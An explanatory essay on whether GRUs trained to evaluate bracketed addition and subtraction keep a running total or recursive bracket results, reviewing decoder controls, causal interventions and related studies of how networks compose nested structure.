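A linear decoder's failure is somewhat more informative for a GRU, because a GRU computes its gates and candidate state from weighted sums of the old hidden state. A recursive network has to add the value of each finished bracket to an earlier result, which is easiest if both values are available in linear form. This argument applies at every symbol, whereas Hupkes and colleagues justified their linear decoders by the linear readout, which the network uses only at the last symbol. Still, the network could convert a value to linear form over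 several steps, since other symbols often come between a closing bracket and the next number.

Using a small neural network as the decoder would test whether the GRU stores the bracket result in a non-linear form. Jiang tried this on the bracket sequences, and it recovered nothing more than the linear decoder had from the networks trained on depth. If it also failed to recover the bracket result from the GRU, the case against recursion would be stronger. If it succeeded, the finding would be ambiguous, because a non-linear decoder could compute the bracket result itself from a signed result and the mode.

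### Could the decoder have memorised the answers?

Soon after the arithmetic experiments, researchers began to worry that high accuracy might show only that the decoder has learned the task. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the decoder to predict these labels from a language model's activations. Because the labels are random, the decoder can succeed at this control task only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

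When predicting parts of speech such as noun and verb, a linear decoder reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real labels but also 92.8% on the random ones, so its accuracy on the real labels was much weaker evidence about the language model.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the arithmetic results. The decoder has only 15 weights and a constant, while 5,000 L9 expressions contain 165,000 symbols, each with its own hidden state. Sixteen parameters are too few to memorise an arbitrary value even for each of the 25 words in the arithmetic language. The linear decoder for parts of speech, by contrast, had tens of thousands of weights.

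The comparison between strategies also works as a control. Both decoders have the same form and number of parameters, and both take the same hidden states as input. If the decoder's power explained why the running total is easy to decode, we'd expect the bracket result to be about as easy. Hewitt and Liang cite the 2018 paper as an example of careful task design, which they list as one way to put a decoder's accuracy in context.

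Other papers question whether control tasks measure what they should. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed random label creates an artificial task, for which the best model is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that its own decoding method scored 74% on a control task, even though other tests suggest that the method contributed little. It therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the decoder.

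Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the data with the help of a model, including the bits for the model itself. A more powerful decoder therefore helps only if it saves more bits than it adds. This would change little in the arithmetic experiment, because both decoders are the same size and 16 parameters add very few bits compared with 165,000 symbols. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the published correlations correspond to a saving of about 1.7 bits per symbol for the running total and 0.2 for the bracket result, so the running total would still be much easier to decode by this measure.

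### Controls that recent work recommends

Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as the way to check a decoder. But recent papers adapt the random labels to the shortcuts available in each task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for sequences. One gives all states at a given position the same random label, so a decoder can succeed only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Jiang shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, which keeps the order of values within each sequence.

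The running total stays constant at brackets and operators, which might make it easy to follow. Shuffling whole sequences of targets between expressions would test this. All L9 expressions have 33 symbols, so each could take its targets from another one. With only 16 parameters, the decoder should fail on the shuffled targets, and position shouldn't help much either, because the running total averages zero at every position. Position may, however, explain part of the 0.93 accuracy for the mode on L9, because the mode is always plus before the first operator and after the last bracket.

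A harder test is to ask how well one could predict the target from simple properties of the input. The hidden states are fully determined by the input and can't contain anything that isn't in it. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore treats baselines that reconstruct the target from the input as part of defining what a decoding result means. For the running total, the obvious baseline is the total that the bracket-ignoring rule would give, in which each number takes the sign of the operator just before it. Under the same assumptions as before, the correlations with the running total are:

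| Compared with the running total | L9L | L9, all shapes | L9R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket result | 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Bracket-ignoring total | 1 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

A network that held only the bracket-ignoring total would therefore fall well short of 0.95 on L9, but it would score perfectly on L9L.

The bracket-ignoring total would also make a better rival target than the bracket result. It changes at the same symbols and by the same amounts as the running total, and only the signs of the changes differ. If a decoder predicted the running total much better than this rival, the difference couldn't be due to the timing or size of the changes. On L9R, the comparison would help show whether the GRU falls back on the rule.

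### Untrained networks

Some information can be decoded even from an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a decoder used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative, and did better than chance. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of a network and comparing the results. With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

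This practice has spread beyond language models. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, pairs every trained model with an untrained copy and also decodes from a simple summary of the input signal.

An untrained twin of the GRU would have random word vectors, so the vector for seven might not lie near those for six and eight. A linear decoder would then do badly simply because it couldn't recover the numbers from their vectors. A fairer twin would keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the recurrent weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends tests with this kind of partial randomisation, and with networks taken from partway through training.

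Such a twin might well retain traces of the numbers it had received, but it would not have learned to combine them with the right signs. Only the first number is added in every expression, so if plus and minus are equally common, a linear decoder given all the numbers so far but no signs could reach a correlation of at most about 0.45 with the running total. An untrained GRU is therefore unlikely to come near 0.95, though nobody has published the measurement.

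### One network out of many

For the bracket result, none of the three publications reports an untrained baseline, shuffled targets, a baseline computed from the input or a non-linear decoder. They also don't compare the two strategies across networks, which may be the most important omission. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking how much a finding varies between networks trained from different random starting weights, and Hupkes and colleagues already had 20 such GRUs.

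The SRNs would also have been a useful comparison, because they had the same training but did much worse on the task. If the running total were about as easy to decode from the three SRNs that failed even on L3 as from the best GRU, good decoding wouldn't explain the GRU's success. If decoding accuracy instead rose as task error fell across all 40 SRNs and GRUs, it would be much harder to attribute the result to the targets or the decoders.

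## Do the networks use the running total that decoders can read?

Even a decoder that passes every control shows only that the hidden state contains the running total. The network might still get its answer another way. To find out whether it uses the total, researchers would have to change the total inside the network and see whether the answer changes with it.

### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

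Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It adds three numbers from 0 to 9 and has three hidden units:

| Unit | What it contains | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first number plus the second | 0 |
| 2 | The sum of all three numbers | 1 |
| 3 | The third number | 0 |

For the input (1, 2, 3), the units contain 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. The output depends only on unit 2, which adds all three numbers at once, so we could set unit 1 to 100 and the output would still be 6. Yet a decoder could read the sum of the first two numbers from unit 1 without error, which might wrongly suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result.

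The same gap can appear in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model, after training it to judge how one sentence relates logically to another. Decoders could read the relation between the sentences' noun phrases at nearly every place the team examined, but interventions showed that the model used this information at only a few of them. Adding a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed didn't change this result.

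Networks can retain information that is irrelevant to their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained an LSTM to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted the letter c at a random position after the first letter, where it was irrelevant to the task. A decoder could still detect the c considerably better than chance. The decoder did less well on smaller networks, although these performed the task about as well.

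The arithmetic GRU has only 15 hidden units, so it has less room for information it doesn't use. The running total is also more relevant than the letter c, since it equals the answer at the last symbol. If the GRU held an unused total in the middle of an expression, its 15 units would have to hold both that total and whatever it used instead, such as a set of unfinished bracket results. These differences make an unused total less likely, but don't rule it out.

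### Two predictions for one expression

The expression (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)) equals -1. Just after the 3, the running total is 6 and the bracket result is -1. Suppose we raise one of these values by 1 inside the network and then let it read the remaining symbols:

- If the network uses the running total, it continues from 7 instead of 6. It then subtracts the 7 and answers 0.
- If the network uses the bracket result, the bracket (2 - 3) now has the value 0 instead of -1. The right operand becomes 7 instead of 6, and the answer is 5 - 7 = -2.
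- If the network doesn't use the value we changed, it still answers -1.

Raising the running total by 1 always raises the answer by 1. Raising the bracket result by 1 raises the answer if the innermost open bracket is added overall in the whole expression, and lowers it if the bracket is subtracted overall. The two predictions therefore differ only inside brackets that are subtracted overall, which fully left-branching expressions don't have.

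We can account for the GRU's ordinary errors by comparing its answers to the same expression with and without the change. If it answers -0.7 without the change, the predicted answers with it are 0.3 and -1.7.

### Moving the hidden state along a decoder's direction

The running total isn't a labelled number that we can overwrite, but the decoder gives a way to change it. The smallest change to the hidden state $h$ that raises the decoder's estimate by $\delta$ is a step in the direction of its weights, $w$:

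$$h' = h + \delta \, \frac{w}{w \cdot w}$$

For example, if the network had only two units, with decoder weights of 2 and 1, $w \cdot w$ would be 5. To raise the estimate by 1, we would add 0.4 to the first unit and 0.2 to the second, since 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. The network would then read the last five symbols of the expression, starting from the altered state.

Raising a decoded value can change a different variable from the one the decoder is named after. Suppose the GRU holds the running total but not the bracket result. The decoder for the bracket result will then rely on the running total, because the two targets are somewhat correlated. If all shapes, operators and numbers are equally common, the best such decoder for L9 gives the running total a weight of about 0.27. Raising its estimate by 1 would require raising the running total by about 3.7, so the answer would move from -1 to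 about 2.7 instead of -2.

The running-total decoder could mislead us in a similar way if the network were recursive. Suppose the network stores the 5 that it has set aside in one unit and the bracket result in another, and the decoder gives these units weights of 1 and 0.5. Raising the decoded total by 1 would add 0.8 to the 5 and 0.4 to the bracket result. Because the bracket has a minus sign, the answer would rise by 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4. It is therefore worth shifting the state along both decoders' directions:

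| What the network uses | Answer after raising the decoded running total by 1 | Answer after raising the decoded bracket result by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the running total | 0 | About 2.7 |
| The bracket result and the 5 set aside, in separate units | -0.6 | -2 |
| Nothing that lies along either direction | -1 | -1 |

A further check is to change the signs, as in (5 + ((2 - 3) + 7)), where every bracket is added. If the network uses a running total, raising the decoded total by 1 should again raise the answer by 1. In the recursive example, the answer would now rise by 1.2 instead of 0.4. A single expression could match the prediction by chance, so the test would need many expressions with different signs and shifts of different sizes.

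### What could go wrong

A decoder's weights show how to read a variable, but not necessarily how the network encodes it. Suppose unit 1 contains the running total plus the mode (+1 or -1), and unit 2 contains only the mode. The decoder can recover the total by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, with weights of 1 and -1. To raise the total by 1, the formula would add 0.5 to unit 1 and subtract 0.5 from unit 2, which also changes the mode. The right change would add 1 to unit 1 and leave unit 2 alone.

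Disturbing the mode could have a much larger effect than the one we want to measure. If the network added the 7 instead of subtracting it, the answer would be 14 instead of 0. To avoid this, we can look for a shift that raises the decoded total by 1 but leaves the mode decoder's output unchanged. In the two-unit example, this gives exactly the right change. We could protect the minus-scope variables in the same way, but not variables that nobody has thought to decode.

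The shift could also put the network in a state it never normally reaches. A GRU's hidden values stay between -1 and 1, and a large shift could push some of them outside this range. Even within the range, the altered values might form a combination the network has never processed. A shift of 1 is probably small enough to avoid the most extreme cases. Running totals in L9 can range from -90 to 90, so if a single unit's value were proportional to the total, it would change by only about 0.01.

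Another way to keep the values realistic is to take them from a different input, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. For a program that adds two numbers and then a third, they replace the first sum for (1, 2, 3) with the first sum for (4, 5, 6). The program then returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If we did the same to unit 1 of the three-unit network, the network would still return 6, which shows that the unit has no effect on the output.

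In the arithmetic GRU, we could transfer a value from (9 - ((6 - 1) + 2)) to (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)). Just after the third number in the first expression, the running total is 4 and the bracket result is 5. Transferring the running total should give 4 - 7 = -3, while transferring the bracket result should give 5 - (5 + 7) = -7.

If we transferred the whole hidden state, the GRU would continue as if it had read the beginning of the other expression, and a correct network would answer -3 whether it was cumulative or recursive. To tell the strategies apart, we have to replace only the part of the state along the decoder's direction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a general procedure for this, which re-expresses the state in new coordinates, swaps some of them, and converts the result back. With a single decoder direction, this is the same as the shift above, with $\delta$ equal to the difference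 between the two decoded values. The transferred value is one the network has reached before, although its combination with the rest of the state may be new.

Neither Veldhoen and colleagues nor Hupkes and colleagues report a test of this kind. Chapter 3 of Hupkes's thesis doesn't either, since its masking test changed the decoder and not the network. Nobody appears to have published such a test on these networks since.

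### An intervention on a language model

The closest evidence comes from a study of grammar by Hupkes, Zuidema and three students. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used decoders to change the states of a language model, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, and tested whether the model gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", for example, the verb has to agree with "estimate", several words earlier.

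Giulianelli and colleagues first trained decoders to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the model later got the verb's number wrong, the decoders were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. They therefore intervened just after the subject. They trained four decoders, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell of each layer, and compared the decoders' predictions with the correct grammatical number. They then adjusted the model's states to make the predictions slightly more accurate, and ran the model on the rest of the sentence. With a linear decoder, this kind of adjustment moves the state along the decoder's weights, as in the test proposed above.

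The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The test set has 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense variants, so these gains amount to about 3 and 18 more correct sentences. The first gain is too small to mean much by itself. The intervention hardly changed how well the model predicted the other words, so it doesn't seem to have disrupted the model generally. Decoders still read the number more accurately several words later, even from gates that the researchers hadn't changed directly.

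Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the decoders found features that the LSTM actually uses. This is reasonable, since a random disturbance would be unlikely to raise accuracy on both sets. But they don't report testing shifts in random directions or towards the wrong number, which would have strengthened the case. Agreement is also an easier test than arithmetic. A push towards the plural only has to make the plural verb more probable than the singular one, while a change of 1 in the running total should change the answer by exactly 1.

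Their results also suggest a problem for the arithmetic decoders. When they trained a separate decoder for each position in the sentence, the subject's decoder did poorly at later positions, but the decoders for the words between the subject and the verb worked well on each other's states. So the LSTM seems to encode the same information in at least two ways. Hupkes and colleagues used one decoder for all symbols. If the GRU encoded its total differently after a number than after a bracket, that decoder's direction would mix the two encodings. An intervention just after a number may work better with a decoder fitted only to states at that point.

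The symbolic guidance in *Diagnostic classification and symbolic guidance to understand and improve recurrent neural networks*, a 2017 workshop paper by Hupkes and Zuidema, is meant to improve networks. Even if a network did better when guided by a symbolic strategy, this wouldn't show that an unguided network had followed that strategy.

### Would an intervention settle the question?

If someone ran the test and the answer always moved by 1 when the decoded total did, this would be good evidence against a recursive network that stores its bracket results without their signs. But it wouldn't rule out a network that stores them with their signs already applied. After the 3 in the worked example, such a network would have 5 in one unit and +1 in another. Raising each unit by 0.5 would raise the answer by 1, just as raising a single total by 1 would.

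We could describe this network as recursive because it keeps the brackets separate, or as cumulative because it holds a running total spread over two units. Adding 1 to either unit has the same effect on the answer, so even changing the units one at a time wouldn't support one description over the other. Intervening on the total can't distinguish the two versions of the mode stack either.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this kind of ambiguity can occur in very small networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then used interchange interventions on every possible group of units to test two algorithms that compute XOR through different intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

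XOR may be an unusually easy test for a wrong algorithm to pass, because its four possible inputs and two possible outputs leave few chances for a wrong prediction. The arithmetic test would cover thousands of expressions with numerical answers, and an algorithm would have to predict both the direction and the size of every change.

Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only has to predict what the network will do or help people control it. A single total and a set of signed results would then be equally good explanations if they made the same predictions. The running total and the bracket result would still be rivals, because they predict different answers, 0 and -2. For anyone who wants a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues discuss using stricter criteria or requiring several complementary kinds of evidence.

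A more general objection concerns causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. According to this theory, an algorithm describes a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding parts of the network. The result depends on how we match variables to parts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the matching can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof also makes a few other assumptions, most importantly that different inputs always produce different internal states. It covers networks that choose between possible outputs, so it doesn't apply directly to a GRU that returns a real number, but the same concern applies.

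The problem also appeared in their experiments. One network, 16 units wide, had to judge whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal. With a flexible non-linear matching, more than 80% of interventions gave the output that the algorithm predicted, even when the network had random weights. In language models with random weights, Sutter and colleagues found a perfect match to an algorithm for working out which of two people receives something in a sentence. In the language model that they followed through training, however, a linear matching came close to perfect only at the end, and it improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

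Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof only shows that a matching exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the matching from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They describe the matchings in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

This objection applies much less to the test proposed for the GRU. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, training adjusted the matching until interventions produced the predicted outputs. In the arithmetic test, the decoder would learn only to read the running total, without any information about what happens after a shift. If shifting the state along the decoder's direction then changed the answers to new expressions by the predicted amounts, the decoder could not have been fitted to produce that result.

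The decoder is linear, so the test could miss a bracket result that the network stores non-linearly. A more flexible decoder might find it, but might also carry out the strategy itself, so we would need to run the same intervention on untrained GRUs to rule that out.

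## When can a network learn to keep a running total?

If the best GRU does use a running total, the reason could lie in the GRU, the arithmetic language or the training. Experiments that vary these give some idea of when other networks would learn the same strategy.

### What might favour a running total

The most obvious reason for the GRU to learn the cumulative strategy is that it needs less memory, holding one total instead of up to seven pending numbers. Nobody has tested this explanation, because all the recurrent networks had 15 hidden units. If it is right, GRUs with 200 units should be more likely to keep bracket results separate. Recurrent networks can do this in principle. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs one that evaluates tree-shaped problems by keeping a stack of unfinished nodes in its hidden state. That network is a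 mathematical construction, so it doesn't show that training would find such a solution.

The gates may also help, since they let a network hold a total unchanged through a run of brackets and update it when a number arrives. The SRNs, which have no gates, did much worse on the task than the GRUs, though they also had only a third as many recurrent weights. The comparison suggests that gates help with the task, but not that they favour one strategy, because nobody decoded either strategy's values from the SRNs and a recursive network would also need to hold values through brackets.

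The readout may also favour a running total, which already equals the answer once the last number has arrived. This is another explanation after the fact, but it could be tested by training GRUs to output something else, such as the value of each bracket as it closes, and comparing the decoders again. Jiang's results on bracket sequences make it plausible that changing the output would have an effect.

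### Can a GRU hold totals of this size?

Adding to a stored value is harder for a GRU than keeping it. Suppose one unit stores the total divided by 100, and the total is 50 when a 7 arrives. With an update gate of 1, the unit would stay at 0.5 and ignore the 7. The gate therefore has to let in the candidate, which must contain the old total as well as the new number. With an update gate of 0 and a reset gate of 1, the new value is

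$$\tanh(0.5 + 0.07) \approx 0.515$$

so the total becomes 51.5 instead of 57. If the unit stored the total divided by 1,000, the result would be 56.9, because tanh hardly changes small values. But the readout would then need a weight of 1,000, which would also magnify any disturbance in the unit. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, here 0.001, so such a weight would take about a million updates to grow, or 1,600 passes through the training set. Sharing the total among several units would allow smaller weights.

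An LSTM adds each new number to its memory cell without squashing the total stored there, so adding 0.07 to 0.5 gives 0.57. It applies tanh to the total only when passing it to the hidden state, so the distortion doesn't build up from one number to the next.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, argue that with finite precision, an LSTM can count without limit in its memory cell but a GRU can't, because a GRU's values stay between -1 and 1. They trained networks with ten units to recognise strings of up to 100 a's followed by the same number of b's. The LSTM worked up to 256 of each. The GRU began accepting strings with one b too many once there were more than 38 a's, well within its training range.

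The arithmetic task is much less demanding. Totals never exceed 70 in absolute value in L7 or 90 in L9, so a network doesn't need an unlimited counter. If a single unit covered that whole range, its steps would be about 0.01, which standard 32-bit numbers can easily distinguish. The total also changes at most nine times, while a counter would have to change 78 times for 39 a's and 39 b's. The arithmetic network can also be less exact, because being off by one adds only 1 to the squared error of a sum, whereas the same error in counting makes the verdict on a string wrong.

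An LSTM's answers have a limit too. The readout uses only the hidden state, whose values lie between -1 and 1, so neither network can give an answer larger than the sum of the absolute values of its readout weights and constant. The LSTM's advantage is that it keeps the total accurate as it reads the expression.

The limited range explains almost none of the rise in error with length. If all numbers are equally common, we'd expect only about one of the 3,000 L7 training expressions to have an answer with an absolute value of 53 or more. On L9, the absolute value exceeds 53 in only about one in 450 answers and 70 in one in 57,000. A GRU that was perfect except that it capped absolute values at 53 would have a mean squared error of less than 0.1 on L9.

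Distortion within the range could matter more, because it affects ordinary totals of 20 or 30 and can build up with each number. It would pull large answers towards zero. Expressions with only plus signs would be the best test for this, since wrong signs can't cause errors there. None of the publications on the arithmetic networks reports such a test.

### Why the operations matter

A running total works for addition and subtraction because changing signs is enough to remove the brackets, but this isn't true for multiplication. Suppose the cumulative program also multiplies the total by the next number after a multiplication sign. For (2 * (3 + 4)), it goes from 2 to 6 and then to 10, but the answer is 14 because the 2 has to multiply the 4 as well as the 3.

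To get this right, the program needs to remember a multiplier. When it reads the multiplication sign, it takes the 2 out of the total and makes it the multiplier for the whole bracket. It then adds 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 to get 14. In a right-branching expression, two stored numbers are always enough. If $v$ is the value still missing from (5 - (2 * (3 + v))), the expression equals

$$5 - 2(3 + v) = -1 - 2v$$

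so the program only needs the total, -1, and the multiplier, -2. Without multiplication the multiplier is always 1 or -1, which is the cumulative mode.

Two numbers are no longer enough when a bracket comes before the multiplication sign. Compare these expressions:

- (5 + ((3 + 4) * 2)) = 19
- (6 + ((2 + 4) * 2)) = 18

After the first 4, the running total is 12 in both expressions, and the remaining symbols are the same. A network that held only the total, the multiplier and the open brackets would therefore give both the same answer. To answer correctly, it also needs the value of the inner bracket, which is 7 in one case and 6 in the other, so it has to store that value separately from the number set aside, as the recursive strategy does. Good evidence that a network keeps a running total in sums and differences is therefore no reason to expect one in arithmetic generally.

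Later work often includes multiplication. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) trains tiny transformers on fully bracketed sums and products, counting only the last digit of the answer, so that ((1 + 2) * (3 + 4)) gives 1. *DeltaProduct* (2025) tests newer recurrent networks on addition, subtraction and multiplication, with and without brackets, again using remainders instead of full answers. Using remainders removes the difficulty of large numbers, but brackets before a multiplication sign are still a problem.

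### Composing from left to right

A network also cannot keep a running total when the task has no numbers to add. In *On Learning Interpreted Languages with Recurrent Models*, Paperno (2022) used phrases about four people and four relations, such as "Ann's child's friend", and the network had to name the person each phrase refers to. Each network learned only one of two versions of the language, with phrases that branch either to the left, as in this example, or to the right, as in "the friend of the child of Ann".

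In the left-branching version, a network can keep track of one person at a time, starting with Ann and moving to her child and then to the child's friend. This is the same kind of accumulation as a running total. In the right-branching version, the network reads the relations before the person they start from, so it has to store the combined effect of "the friend of the child of" on each of the four people.

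Paperno trained ten LSTMs and ten GRUs, each with 256 hidden units, on phrases with up to a given number of content words (names and relations). The networks were tested on new phrases with that maximum number of content words. Training began with the shortest phrases and added longer ones every ten passes through the data. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

| Content words in test phrases | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
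|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Right-branching | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Left-branching, all lengths from the start | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The test sets for the shortest phrases are tiny, with six phrases of three words, but the difference between the first two rows holds at every length. After training on phrases of up to three words, GRUs also reached 96% accuracy on left-branching phrases of seven words, and LSTMs reached 77%.

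The networks' mistakes on right-branching phrases resemble the bracket-ignoring rule because the networks used only the nearest information. They gave the same answer for "the friend of the enemy of Ann" as for "the enemy of Ann". This may explain the odd pattern in the second row. If nobody is their own friend, enemy, parent or child, the answer for the last two words is always wrong for a three-word phrase, which adds one more relation. When a phrase adds two more, that answer is sometimes right, because two relations can cancel out, as when the friend of a person's friend is that same person.

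Paperno attributes the asymmetry to the number of possibilities a network reading from left to right has to distinguish. For $k$ people, there are $k$ states in the left-branching version, but up to $k^k$ functions from people to people in the right-branching one. With four people, that is 4 states and 256 functions. (Paperno describes every relation as one-to-one, which leaves only 24 functions, but that is still six times the number of states.) In the arithmetic language, the unfinished part of a right-branching expression reduces to a total and a sign. That may be why the GRUs learned something useful about right-branching expressions and Paperno's networks, with 17 times as many units, did not.

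The tasks also differ in how training rewards a partial solution. An arithmetic network's error falls as it gets more of the signs right, but an answer that names a person is either right or wrong. This could be why Paperno's networks needed to train on short phrases first while Hupkes and colleagues reported no such ordering for theirs, though no experiment has tested this.

### Longer or deeper?

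A network that keeps a running total no longer has to store numbers, but it still has to store modes. Experiments on nested grammar show how hard storing modes may be. In "The boys that the girl likes run", the network has to remember that "boys" is plural while it processes "girl" and "likes". The verbs arrive in the reverse order of their nouns, and the network must still know separately whether each noun is singular or plural, so a single total can't replace the list. Nested agreement is therefore closer to the cumulative program's mode stack than to its total.

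In *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained six types of recurrent network on an artificial language of this kind, including SRNs, GRUs, LSTMs and two types with a built-in stack. They made nine training sets, varying how often sentences nested and how many filler words they contained. They tested the networks on sentences with one to ten nested noun-verb pairs and up to 32 filler words between one noun or verb and the next.

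All six types could handle longer gaps than in training, mostly when there was little nesting. One LSTM trained on gaps of up to 16 filler words handled 32 when there was a single noun-verb pair. But no type, even those with a stack, generalised systematically to deeper nesting. The LSTMs tended to get the innermost verbs right, and sometimes the outermost one, but did poorly on those in between.

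Bernardy (2018), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?*, found a similar contrast between counting and remembering. With one type of bracket, a network can detect when every bracket has closed by keeping a running total, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. LSTMs and GRUs did this with over 99% accuracy. With five types, the networks had to remember the type of every open bracket. After training on strings of up to 10 brackets, an LSTM stayed above 88% accuracy on strings of up to 18. A GRU's accuracy fell almost to the 20% expected from guessing at the last bracket. On deeper nesting, the standard networks did better than chance but far from perfectly.

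The arithmetic experiments don't separate length from depth. If all shapes are equally common, 15% of L8 expressions and 34% of L9 expressions nest more deeply than anything in training. The full mode stack has 64 possible states in L7 and 256 in L9, so three quarters of the L9 states can't occur in training. Paperno suspects that the arithmetic GRUs memorised particular small stacks instead of learning a general rule, and cites their poor results on right-branching expressions. That evidence doesn't fit the claim well, because the cumulative program never uses a stored mode in those expressions.

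A better test would compare L9 expressions of up to six levels with those of seven or eight. It should use mixed shapes with many minus signs, because in fully left-branching expressions every stored mode is a plus. The GRU's error should jump at the seventh level if it had memorised small stacks, but rise gradually if it had learned a general rule and applied it imprecisely.

Deep nesting also causes errors in much larger networks when they have to evaluate brackets one by one. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) trained a transformer with 11.9 million parameters on nested operations, such as sums that keep only the last digit. The training examples had up to five levels of nesting, and the model wrote out the value of every inner operation. In the best reported set-up, accuracy fell from 0.996 at five levels to 0.330 at six.

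A single 32-bit number is precise enough to store the eight modes needed for L9. Weiss and colleagues describe a known construction that stores a stack in the digits of such a number, with room for about 15 entries. They doubt that training would find such a delicate solution. But in one LSTM, Lakretz and colleagues found a unit that carried the grammatical number of three nested nouns, with information about earlier nouns stored as smaller differences. When they switched this unit off, the LSTM's accuracy on several of the outer verbs fell close to chance or below for singular nouns. Trained networks can therefore come to depend on a compact store of this kind, at least for a few levels of nesting.

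### Later studies of intermediate values

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 examine the internal workings of networks that evaluate nested expressions, and none of those discussed here tests a running total against a bracket result.

The closest study is by Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, expressions with three numbers and two operators, some with brackets. To see what the model was computing, they applied its output layer to the activations of earlier layers. In 63.6% of the 4,401 expressions that the model answered correctly, the result of the first operation (9 in 2 + 3 * 3) became the top prediction at some layer, as one would expect if the model evaluates the parts separately. But every expression combined addition or subtraction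 with multiplication or division, so a plain running total was never a workable alternative.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also report that linear decoders predicted the intermediate results well from an early layer. That is weaker evidence, because a decoder with access to two numbers can add them itself. It can even approximate their product, since the best weighted sum of two numbers that range evenly from 1 to 9 accounts for 88% of the variation in their product. Expressions such as (9 - (6 - 2)) would allow a fairer comparison, because the running total after the 6 is 3 and the inner bracket equals 4.

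Some models may not form partial sums at all. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines a language model on an arithmetic task with three numbers. Switching off one component reduced accuracy from 100% to 73.7%, but the component's output didn't resemble the sum of any two of the numbers and didn't depend much more on one number than on the others. The component may combine all three at once. The evidence covers only values encoded the way the model would output them, so it could miss a partial sum stored differently.

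Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied accumulation directly, though without brackets. They trained transformers on sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects to give the current order after each one. The current order is like a running total, with rearrangements in place of numbers. Li and colleagues used decoders and interventions to compare several possible algorithms, and found that the models combined neighbouring rearrangements into groups that roughly doubled in length from layer to layer. They found no evidence that the models updated the order one step at a time.

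Some of the models took a shortcut, first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. These models generally did less well on longer sequences. The cumulative mode similarly depends on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even.

A decoder could find the current order in these transformers even though they never updated it step by step. A GRU is more constrained because everything it retains about earlier symbols has to pass through its hidden state at every step. Step-by-step accumulation is therefore more natural for a GRU than for a transformer, whatever is being accumulated.

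Li and colleagues also found that two models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms. The 20 arithmetic GRUs differed in more than that, so some of them may have learned a different strategy from the one that Hupkes and colleagues examined.
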